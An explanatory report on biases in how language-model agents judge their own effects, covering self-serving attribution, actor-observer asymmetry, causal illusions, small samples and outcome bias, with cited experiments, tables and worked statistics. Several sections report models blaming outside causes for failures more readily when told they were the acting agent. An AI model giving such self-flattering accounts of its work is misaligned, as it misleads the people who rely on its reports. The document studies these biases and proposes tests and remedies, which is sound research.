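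Self-serving attribution means crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances. For example, a student might credit hard work for passing an exam but blame unfair questions for failing one. People also tend to overestimate their share of joint work. This is a different error because it can extend to things nobody is proud of. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked husbands and wives how much of the responsibility for various household activities was theirs. In most couples, the two estimates added up to more than the whole, even for causing arguments. Spouses also remembered more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's, and those with the most lopsided memories tended to claim the largest shares.

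Psychologists have long disagreed about why people do this. One explanation is that they want to protect their self-esteem or look good to others. Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, argued that much of the evidence could be explained without such a motive. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so they see a success as the result of what they did and a failure as the result of something that got in the way. Tetlock and Levi (1982) concluded that the experiments of the time could not show which explanation was right, because either could account for most of the results.

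The information account applies to an agent whether or not it has anything like self-esteem. The agent's transcript contains every message it sent to a job seeker, but perhaps nothing about the caseworker's calls or the former colleague who passed on a tip. Even if the agent judged this record impartially, it could claim too much credit, as the spouses did. Motives are harder to establish in a model. A model may also have learned to explain outcomes in self-serving ways from the many examples in the human writing it was trained on.

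### How models divide credit and blame

To tell whether models favor themselves, we first need to know how they judge others. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), three models assigned responsibility and rewards to team members. The models mostly went by how much each member had actually done, while people also considered how hard members had tried and how hard they could have tried. *Actual or counterfactual?*, a later study of ten models by Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, found this difference between models and people when teams failed but not when they succeeded. An agent that judged itself by how much it had done would count the messages it sent, without considering what the job seeker would have done anyway.

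*Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models also tend to attribute other people's successes to effort or ability and their failures to outside causes. So an agent that attributes its own success to skill and its own failure to bad luck may be judging itself the same way it judges everyone else. A test of self-serving attribution therefore needs a comparison case in which someone else did the same thing.

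Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, asked agents directly how responsible they were for a shared result. In each round of a game, two players each chose how far to venture toward a predator. Going farther brought a larger reward and more danger. The pair ended up halfway between their two choices and shared the outcome. Each player then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a capture between itself and its partner. The researchers ran 800 agents, all copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B with cautious, neutral or bold personas, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

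On a scale from 0 (the partner was fully responsible) to 1 (the rater was fully responsible), people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, while the agents claimed 0.031 more. The agents' ratings also varied much less, and 74% were exactly at the midpoint. In the human pairs, the asymmetry came mostly from players who had made the safer choice. On average, they took 47% of the credit and 30% of the blame. Among the agents, it came from players who had made the riskier choice. They took 66% of the credit and 57% of the blame, although their choices had increased the danger as well as the reward.

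This is the clearest sign so far that a model claims credit more readily than blame for an outcome it helped cause, but the difference is small and the evidence comes from one model. The agents never judged a pair they weren't part of, so we don't know whether Llama would have been just as generous to a third party. Okada and colleagues also didn't check the claimed shares against what each choice had contributed, which they could have calculated from the rules of the game.

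### Explaining failures as the actor or the observer

A better test keeps the record the same and changes who acted. In psychology, the actor-observer asymmetry is people's supposed tendency to explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character or ability. Malle's 2006 review of 173 studies found almost no asymmetry overall. The asymmetry appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones, as one would expect if people explained events in whatever way reflected best on themselves.

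Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested six models for the asymmetry. They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failures in which either the agent or something outside it could plausibly be at fault. In one, an agent asks another to clean up some code, and the second agent deletes functions that appear to be unused. The request was vague, but the second agent could have asked for clarification. Each model saw every record twice, once after being told that it had performed the actions itself and once after being told that it was reviewing another agent's actions. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one.

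The table gives the number of failures, out of 100, that each model blamed on the agent, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.

| Model | Agent pairs: told "you did this" | Agent pairs: told "another agent did this" | Agent and user: told "you did this" | Agent and user: told "another agent did this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | 65 | 95 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 56 | 73 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37 | 55 | 80 | 96 |
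| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 62 | 85 | 96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 61 | 55 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 53 | 77 | 92 |

Every model blamed the agent less often when the prompt said that the model was that agent. Li and colleagues report that most models, in over 20% of cases, blamed circumstances when told they were the agent but blamed the agent when they were not. The rate was over 20% for all six models when the other party was another agent, but for only two when it was a human user. When a user was involved, most models blamed the agent in the great majority of cases whatever role the prompt gave them, perhaps because their training discourages them from faulting users.

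Three features of the test make the result harder to interpret. The prompts changed the model's job as well as who had taken the action, and a reviewer is supposed to find fault, so the role itself may have affected the ratings. The records also had no correct answer, so the test can show inconsistency but not whether the actor was too lenient or the reviewer too harsh. Finally, every record describes a failure, and the experiment would need successes as well to distinguish a general difference between actors and observers from a self-serving one.

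Li and colleagues tested a remedy on failures with a known cause. They trained a small model to state its first explanation, argue against it and then settle on an answer. On financial questions, where a failure could come from missing documents or bad reasoning, the trained model named the right cause 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% without this training. It blamed circumstances when it was the actor but the agent when it was the observer in 5.4% of cases, down from 22.7%. However, the comparison prompts cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical reviewer, so they may have caused some of the bias that the training reduced.

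An agent's position can also make it look as though it is protecting itself. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain of companies tried to trace a defect to its source. In one version, GPT agents were right 37.2% of the time when the defect came from another company, but only 6.1% of the time when it came from their own. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same position. An agent at the point where the defect entered had found it in the material it received, so it blamed someone earlier in the chain.

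### Learning more from one's own successes

An agent can favor its own actions without ever claiming credit in words, if it learns more from outcomes that went well than from outcomes that went badly. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested this with Claude v1.3, an early model. The model repeatedly chose between two slot machines, with the results of earlier plays listed in its prompt. The researchers then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to its choices:

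V ← V + α (r − V)

V is the value a player expects from a machine, r is the machine's latest payout, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much the expectation changes. The fitted model has separate learning rates for payouts better than expected (α⁺) and worse than expected (α⁻).

When Claude had chosen the machine, α⁺ was 0.35 and α⁻ was 0.08. Suppose a machine pays +1 half the time and −1 the rest of the time, so that it is worth 0 on average. A player who kept using it with these learning rates would come to expect an average of

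(0.35 − 0.08)/(0.35 + 0.08) ≈ 0.63

which is what a machine that wins about 81% of the time would really pay. For plays that the prompt attributed to someone else, a single learning rate for good and bad surprises described Claude's behavior best. When the prompt also revealed what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, and Claude learned more from disappointing results than from good ones. In both cases, it gave more weight to results that made its choice look right.

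Similar experiments had found the same pattern in people. It need not be irrational, because Schubert and colleagues also found it in small networks trained solely to win as much as possible on such tasks. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about the method. A perfectly unbiased learner changes its mind less and less as evidence accumulates, so it switches machines less often. When Godara fitted the usual model with separate learning rates to such a learner's choices, the fit still showed a bias in favor of good news. The learning rates of 0.35 and 0.08 therefore summarize Claude's choices well, but they don't establish that it held inflated beliefs.

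Either way, Claude was learning about the machines, not about its own skill. An agent that learned about its messages this way would come to overvalue the kinds it had chosen to send. If it kept choosing them because it overvalued them, its errors could compound.

### A test of self-credit

No one appears to have published a study that varies only who acted and has a model estimate how much of the success the action caused. Most of the parts for such a study are in the experiments above. A model would read the record of an agent that messaged 100 job seekers, 44 of whom found work, and answer the question "How many of these people would have found work without a message?" Subtracting the answer from 44 gives the number of jobs the model credits to the messages, so an answer of 30 would credit them with 14.

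Suppose a model answers 30 when the messages are its own and 36 when they are another agent's. If the true figure is 40, as in the running example, it overestimates the effect in both cases. Of the 10 extra jobs it credits to its own messages, 4 are due to its general optimism about messages and 6 to its having written them. Experimenters could take the true figure from an unpublished randomized trial and show the model only the people who received messages.

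Both versions would need to use the same record and give the model the same job, without mentioning a reviewer. The messages should sometimes appear in the model's own earlier turn and sometimes in the user's, because the structure of the conversation may matter more than the wording of a label. The model should have written some of the messages itself. Experimenters could also include the base rate in half of the records. If the model then stopped overestimating the effect in those records, missing information would have been the main problem.

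The test would also need records of messages that did harm, such as a case where 36 people found work but 40 would have without a message. A self-serving model would give higher estimates of the benefit and lower estimates of the harm when the messages were its own. A model that only exaggerated its own importance, like the spouses who took too much responsibility for their arguments, would give higher estimates of both. Asking the model separately to rate how well the messages were written would show whether it gave its own messages more credit simply because it rated their writing higher.

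## Inferring an effect from what happened next

When things improve after an agent acts, the action may have caused the improvement, or the improvement may have been coming anyway. The simplest conclusion is that the action worked. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes people reasoning this way about pills: "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." The conclusion is often right, since effects tend to follow soon after their causes.

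### Contingency

Suppose an agent sends exercises to 90 of 100 people with back pain and sends nothing to the other ten. A month later, 63 of the 90 have recovered, as have seven of the ten.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sent exercises | 63 (a) | 27 (b) |
| Agent did nothing | 7 (c) | 3 (d) |

The contingency between an action and an outcome is the difference between how often the outcome occurs with the action and how often it occurs without it. Psychologists call this difference ΔP:

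ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here P(outcome | action) is the proportion of people given the exercises who recovered, so ΔP = 63/90 − 7/10 = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The agent has seen 63 people recover after its help, but people recovered just as often without it. If nine of the ten people it left alone had recovered, ΔP would be −0.2, which would suggest that the exercises did harm, even though the agent would still have seen 63 people recover after its help.

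ΔP can differ from the effect. An agent that chooses whom to help introduces confounders, which is why the job-search agent found a 14-point difference when the true effect was 4 points. Chance also affects ΔP, since one more recovery among the ten people would change it by 0.1. Calculating ΔP would still keep an agent from counting only cell a.

### What makes the illusion stronger

A causal illusion is belief in an effect where the data show none. Psychologists usually study it by asking people to play the role of a doctor. Participants typically see the records of 20 to 100 fictitious patients, one at a time, showing whether each patient took a drug and whether they recovered. They then rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The experimenters make the recovery rate the same with and without the drug (ΔP = 0), so the right answer is 0, but people often give much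 higher ratings.

Matute and colleagues reviewed twenty years of their own group's experiments on this illusion. The illusion was stronger when more patients took the drug and when recovery was common, for example 75% rather than 25%. Both conditions put more cases in cell a, which people tend to give extra weight. In the back pain example, an agent that treated 90 people would see 63 recoveries after its help, and an agent that treated ten would see only seven, although ΔP is 0 either way.

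In some versions, participants decide who gets the drug, and they give it more than half the time, according to *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports a correlation of 0.42 between how often participants gave a useless medicine and how much control they thought they had. Matute and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people gave a useless drug more often when it had no side effects, and became more convinced that it worked. An agent's messages take almost no effort to send, so it has little reason to hold back.

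When the supposed cause is a person's own action, psychologists call the error an illusion of control. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the true odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Just before the draw, people who had chosen their ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while people whose ticket the experimenter had chosen wanted $1.96.

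Choosing may not have caused that gap. The tickets had pictures of football players on them, and people may have liked the ones they picked. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket that went on to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made anyone feel more likely to win. When it seemed to, some participants had already believed one option was luckier and picked it.

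Matute's group paired each participant who gave out a useless drug with one who only watched the same patients, treatments and results. Participants rated the drug about the same whether they had acted or watched, and the ratings depended more on how often patients got the drug. In a computer simulation, a simple learning rule that only corrects prediction errors also overestimated the effect of a useless cause for a while, and it recovered most slowly when the cause and the outcome were both common. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* likewise found that sensitivity to chance correlations between actions and outcomes was enough to produce illusions of control. So even an agent with no bias toward crediting itself could overestimate its effect because it often acts on problems that often go away by themselves.

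### Acting when things are at their worst

An agent that steps in when things are at their worst will tend to see improvement even if it does nothing useful. Extreme results are usually due partly to chance, and the same luck rarely repeats, so the next result tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* points out that patients typically seek care when their symptoms are worse than average, so they will probably feel better later with or without treatment.

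Suppose a tutoring agent follows a student's weekly quiz scores. Each week the score is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, whatever it was the week before. The agent sends an encouraging message only after a 50, and the messages have no effect.

| This week's score | Does the agent write? | Average change by next week | Chance of a higher score next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | +20 | 80% |
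| 60 | No | +10 | 60% |
| 70 | No | 0 | 40% |
| 80 | No | −10 | 20% |
| 90 | No | −20 | 0% |

The agent sees the score rise by an average of 20 points after its messages, and never sees it fall. After weeks when it doesn't write, the score falls by an average of five points. Calculating ΔP would also mislead the agent. The score rises after 80% of the messages and after 30% of the weeks without one, so ΔP is 0.5 even though the messages have no effect. This week's score is a confounder, because it determines both whether the agent writes and how much room the score has to rise. To find the effect, the agent would need to know what happens after a score of 50 when it doesn't write, but it always writes after a 50.

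Real scores carry over to some extent from week to week. If they have the same average and spread every week, the standard prediction is

predicted next score = average + r × (this score − average)

where r is the correlation between one week's score and the next. In the example r is 0, so the prediction after a 50 is the average, 70. If r were 0.5, the prediction would be 60, and the agent would see a rise of 10 points instead of 20. Regression can also make a harmless action look harmful. If the agent in the example wrote to congratulate the student after every 90, it would see scores drop by 20 points on average and might conclude that praise does damage.

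### Judging data that someone else supplies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave language models the doctor task. They created 1,000 medical scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 patients in which ΔP was 0. The treatments and illnesses ranged from real ones, such as paracetamol for fever, to invented ones, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn". Each model read the whole list and rated the treatment from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario. The median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correct rating was 0, which made up 20.5% of the results for Gemini, 4.6% for Claude and none for GPT-4o mini. The models rated the invented treatments no lower than the real ones, so knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the high ratings.

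The rating scale may explain part of these results. It had no option for rating a treatment as harmful, and the correct answer was at the bottom of the scale, which people tend to avoid and models may avoid too. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) tested this objection on people in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. Participants watched a light and an electric shock occur, with the shock equally likely whether or not the light came on (ΔP = 0), then rated whether the light caused the shock. Some used a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes), and others used one from −100 (definitely prevents) to 100, with "no effect" in the middle.

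When the light and the shock each occurred 75% of the time, the average rating was 56.8 on the one-sided scale and 39.3 on the two-sided one. When each occurred half the time, the averages were 43.0 and 17.0. The one-sided scale therefore exaggerated an illusion that also appeared on the two-sided scale. Someone answering at random would average 50 on a one-sided scale, so Claude's median of 50 could partly reflect uncertainty, but GPT-4o mini's 75.7 is harder to explain that way.

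Carro and colleagues did not test people, so they couldn't tell whether the models did worse than people. The averages of 56.8 and 43.0 show roughly how people answer on a similar scale, and the three models fall on both sides of them. The comparison is loose because Ng's participants watched events one at a time, while the models read a list about medicine. Ng and colleagues also asked people how often the shock occurred with and without the light. In the half-and-half version, people got both rates nearly right but still tended to say that the light caused shocks. The models weren't asked similar questions, so we don't know whether they miscounted the recoveries or counted correctly and drew the wrong conclusion.

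The models had to reply with only a number, which made counting difficult because they had to tally up to 100 records and compare two proportions without writing down any steps. In the scenario that Carro and colleagues print in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did three of the six who didn't take it. The list begins with all 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, so the order could also have influenced the ratings.

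All three models date from 2024. Agents can now reason in writing before answering, or run a short program to count the records, but the experiment tested neither. The experiment is good evidence that these models reported effects that weren't there when they had to give a quick number, but weak evidence about agents in use today.

The same models looked less biased on a different task. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked them to write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about coincidental correlations. Claude's headlines suggested causation 17.5% of the time, Gemini's 28.9% and GPT-4o mini's 35.4%. A published figure for press releases written by people is 22%.

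Models can even come closer than people to the rules of probability when they are told what causes what. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) described situations in which either of two independent causes could produce an effect. For example, big cities and low interest in religion might each increase social mobility. If mobility is high and we learn that a society has big cities, we have less reason to suspect low interest in religion. Statisticians call this explaining away, and people do too little of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did more of it than the 48 students who answered the same questions, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't do it at all. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most did more explaining away than people and, unlike people, correctly treated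 the two causes as independent.

Most of the models also left less room than people did for causes that nobody had mentioned. Dettki and colleagues measured this by fitting a formula to each model's answers. When both causes are present, it is

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either of them. Most models answered as if the named causes were strong and b was low. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompts did not specify whether to consider other causes. But b plays the part of a base rate, so an agent that assumed too low a b in its own work would overestimate its effect.

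### Gathering the data

An agent often chooses what to try next, which partly determines what it will learn. Confirmation bias here means choosing tests that fit what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and let them ask about other sets of three. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and asks about 8-10-12 gets a yes and learns little. Asking about 1-2-3 also gets a yes, because the rule is any three increasing numbers, and that answer disproves the guess.

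Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play this game with various rules for up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They tested eleven setups, including some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all eleven favored tests that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned on, tried about one set of numbers that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted it, and found 41% of the rules. When prompted to make each new set opposite to the last in some respect, it tried more than one contradicting set for every two fitting ones and found 61%.

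This prompt and another, which asked for a second rule covering everything the first excluded, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six setups with reasoning. Results for the five setups without reasoning were mixed. But biased testing was only part of the difficulty. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its tests became more one-sided.

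Testing cases that fit a belief can show that the belief is wrong, so it is not always a bias. If an agent thinks its exercises help everyone with back pain but they help only younger people, sending them to more people could expose the error. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can disprove a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess, but they used mostly broad rules. When most people recover anyway, sending the exercises to more people will mainly produce more recoveries that seem to support the agent's belief. The agent learns more by seeing what happens to people who don't get them.

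Some models are good at finding causes when they can experiment freely. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults and six models place objects on an imaginary machine to discover which ones switched it on. In the harder version, the machine needed certain objects together, so testing objects one at a time would never switch it on. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, while 34 of 51 people did so. The other models ranged from 15 of 24 for GPT-5 mini to 1 of 24 for DeepSeek's chat model. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally fall short of the top human performers, but they count only people who got everything right as top performers, so no model could have beaten them.

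People did better when they ran their own tests. In the harder version, 69% of those who did so identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results from someone else's. Personal involvement had made little difference in the drug experiments by Matute's group, perhaps because those participants were trying to cure patients rather than find out how something worked.

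It is much easier to infer an effect with the machine than with a person who has back pain, because the machine never switches itself on. Taking the objects off shows what happens without them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a similar but less predictable machine. In one version, the rule changed partway through. Agents did better there with a plan that divided the work into stages of exploring and checking, and with software that alerted them when a rule seemed to have stopped working. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. In the version most like helping people, the right objects switched the machine on only some of the time, and neither addition reliably helped.

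*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models bet on a simulated slot machine, where outcomes depended on chance. It quotes responses that it classes as illusions of control, including some in which models read patterns into a few results. It also treats the phrase "my strategy" as a sign of this illusion, though a model might use the phrase without believing that it could influence the machine.

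In the rule and machine experiments, the models had to find out how something worked, and leaving an object off the machine had no downside. Matute and colleagues found that people's goals affected how they judged useless treatments. People who tried to produce as many recoveries as possible acted often and developed the illusion that the treatment worked. People who were told to test the treatment by using it about half the time usually judged it accurately. An agent instructed only to help would have good reason to send exercises to all 100 people with back pain. Cells c and d would then both be 0, so the agent could not calculate ΔP.

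## Rules drawn from a handful of outcomes

Even an agent that knows the base rate can misjudge whether its actions helped if it looks at too few people. Many agents write lessons, which are notes from past runs that they read before later ones. Suppose the job-search agent starts naming a contact person in its messages, and six of the first ten people who get this version find work. Four would be normal, because 40% of people find work anyway. The agent might write the lesson "Name a contact person, because it gets more people hired", even though chance often produces two extra successes among ten people.

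### What ten people can show

If naming a contact makes no difference, each of the ten people still has a 40% chance of finding work. The probability that exactly k of them do is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of ten. This gives 11.1% for six successes, 4.2% for seven, 1.1% for eight and 0.2% for nine or ten. Together that is about 17%, so a useless strategy tried on ten people shows six or more successes about one time in six.

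Agents can produce new strategies very easily, which makes the problem worse. If an agent tries ten useless strategies on ten people each, the chance that at least one strategy reaches six successes is about 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The best of the ten has 6.4 successes on average, but the agent can expect only the usual four when it tries that strategy on the next ten people.

A strategy that works produces much the same results. If naming a contact raises the success rate from 40% to 44%, six or more of the ten people will find work 24% of the time, compared with 17% if it does nothing. The agent's result, exactly six successes, has a probability of 15.0% if the strategy works and 11.1% if it doesn't. An agent that initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the strategy works at about 57%.

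To separate 44% from 40% reliably, an agent needs far more people, some who get the new message and some who don't. Researchers commonly design a test so that it has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

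The middle bracket adds the variances of the two groups, each p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome, and 0.04 is the effect. With 2,400 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.4 percentage points. To pass the test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points. A true effect of 4 points is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the observed difference will pass the test 80% of the time.

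Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take only about 95 people per group, but few messages have an effect that large. The Los Angeles texting trial, which had 5,537 job seekers, was about the right size for an effect of 4 points.

Small samples are more informative when the base rate is low. If only 1% of people would have found work anyway, two or more in a group of ten would do so by chance less than once in 200 tries. For the same reason, a coding agent can often learn from a single repair.

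### The law of small numbers

People rarely do this arithmetic, and their intuitions about it are poor. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that another ten people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate is 48%. If the first experiment measured the effect exactly, a group half the size would on average give z = 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just below the 1.645 needed for significance. Only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

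The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples closely resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman used "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that small samples do too. They imagine a psychologist who finds that four of the first five infants prefer the same one of two toys and feels fairly confident that infants like it better. If infants had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still happen three times in eight.

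Another question in the survey described a student who finds a striking effect in 40 animals, then repeats the experiment with 20 more and gets a weaker result in the same direction. The difference could easily be due to chance, yet the most popular recommendation, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that someone who always finds a causal explanation never notices chance variation, so experience won't correct the belief. An agent instructed to write a lesson after every run is in the same position, because it has to explain every result, even those due to chance.

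Later experiments that paid people for accuracy found the same tendency. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, reported that participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, but underestimated how often large samples would be close to an even split.

Language models can rely on even smaller samples than people do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options for 100 rounds and saw the results of both after each round. In one game, the first option always gave 0 points, while the second gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The models mostly chose the second option. They avoided it right after a 10-point loss but had almost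 entirely gone back to it one round later.

Across four games, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched those of a player who looks only at the previous round, depending on the model and how it received its history. For people, the figure was 67%. The tendency persisted even when the prompt listed every past result and the models could have averaged the payoffs.

These models are from 2024, and some later ones have the opposite problem. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek switched options after only 3% to 9% of losses in one setup, and early wins made them more likely to stay with their first choice. One possible reason for the difference is that Horowitz and Plonsky always showed what the other option would have yielded, which gave the models a reason to switch. In both experiments, a few outcomes had too much influence: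 the latest ones in Horowitz and Plonsky's, and the earliest in the 2026 paper's.

The latest outcome deserves more weight when conditions are changing than when they are stable. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models forecast the next day's demand for a product from past sales. The best forecast ignored the latest fluctuation when average demand was stable and followed it almost completely when the average kept shifting. Like people, the models reacted too much in the stable case and too little in the shifting one.

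### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A lesson usually recommends a decision as well as describing a result. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it turned out well, even if the outcome reveals nothing new about whether the decision was sensible. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), 20 students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

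In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people. They calculated that even the original design, in which each person rated both outcomes, would have needed at least 239 people to reliably detect the smallest effect in the 1988 results. In the new version, each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger bias than in 1988. The bias also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count.

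Outcomes are sometimes good evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey compare drawing cards from an unknown deck, which reveals something about how many are red, with drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back, which reveals nothing new. An agent trying its first message of a new kind is like someone drawing from the unknown deck, and it should learn a little from each result. Once it has a log of several hundred runs, its position is much closer to drawing from the ordinary deck, and one more result should hardly affect its choice.

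### Lessons written from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether models turn chance outcomes into written lessons that affect later decisions. The experiment used 256 invented office and computing tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. A log gave the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

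For each task, Nakayashiki wrote the record of a previous run in which an agent had used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the outcome. Failures were temporary errors that revealed nothing about the tool. A model then read the record and wrote a lesson from it, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published agent memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. Finally, a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. It could see the log, the result of the previous run and one note.

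In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other's stays at 60.4%. Every task was designed so that no single result would change which tool was the better choice.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in all. After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note instead, the figure was 0.4%, and with a lesson written from a success of the same tool it was also 0.4%. Nakayashiki's main measure compares how much the failure changed the choice with the lesson and with the irrelevant note:

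(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 0.1 figures are the rates after a success. When models read the failure lesson but learned that the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson therefore led models to choose the worse tool when it was combined with a reported failure.

Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Without that statement, it was reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake. Even then, the lesson added no observations to those already in the log and the report of the previous run. But the prompt described the note only as coming from earlier runs, so a model might have treated it as drawing on more experience than it did.

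The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. The last two columns give the rates under two changed versions of the instructions for writing lessons.

| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Irrelevant note | Lesson, with advice to judge the decision | Lesson, one instruction for both outcomes |
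|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
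| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The first change added three sentences asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The second reduced the average more, but it altered two things at once, so we can't tell which helped. Neither change made much difference to Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki didn't test whether agents with these instructions would still learn from a failure that matters, such as a tool that has permanently stopped working.

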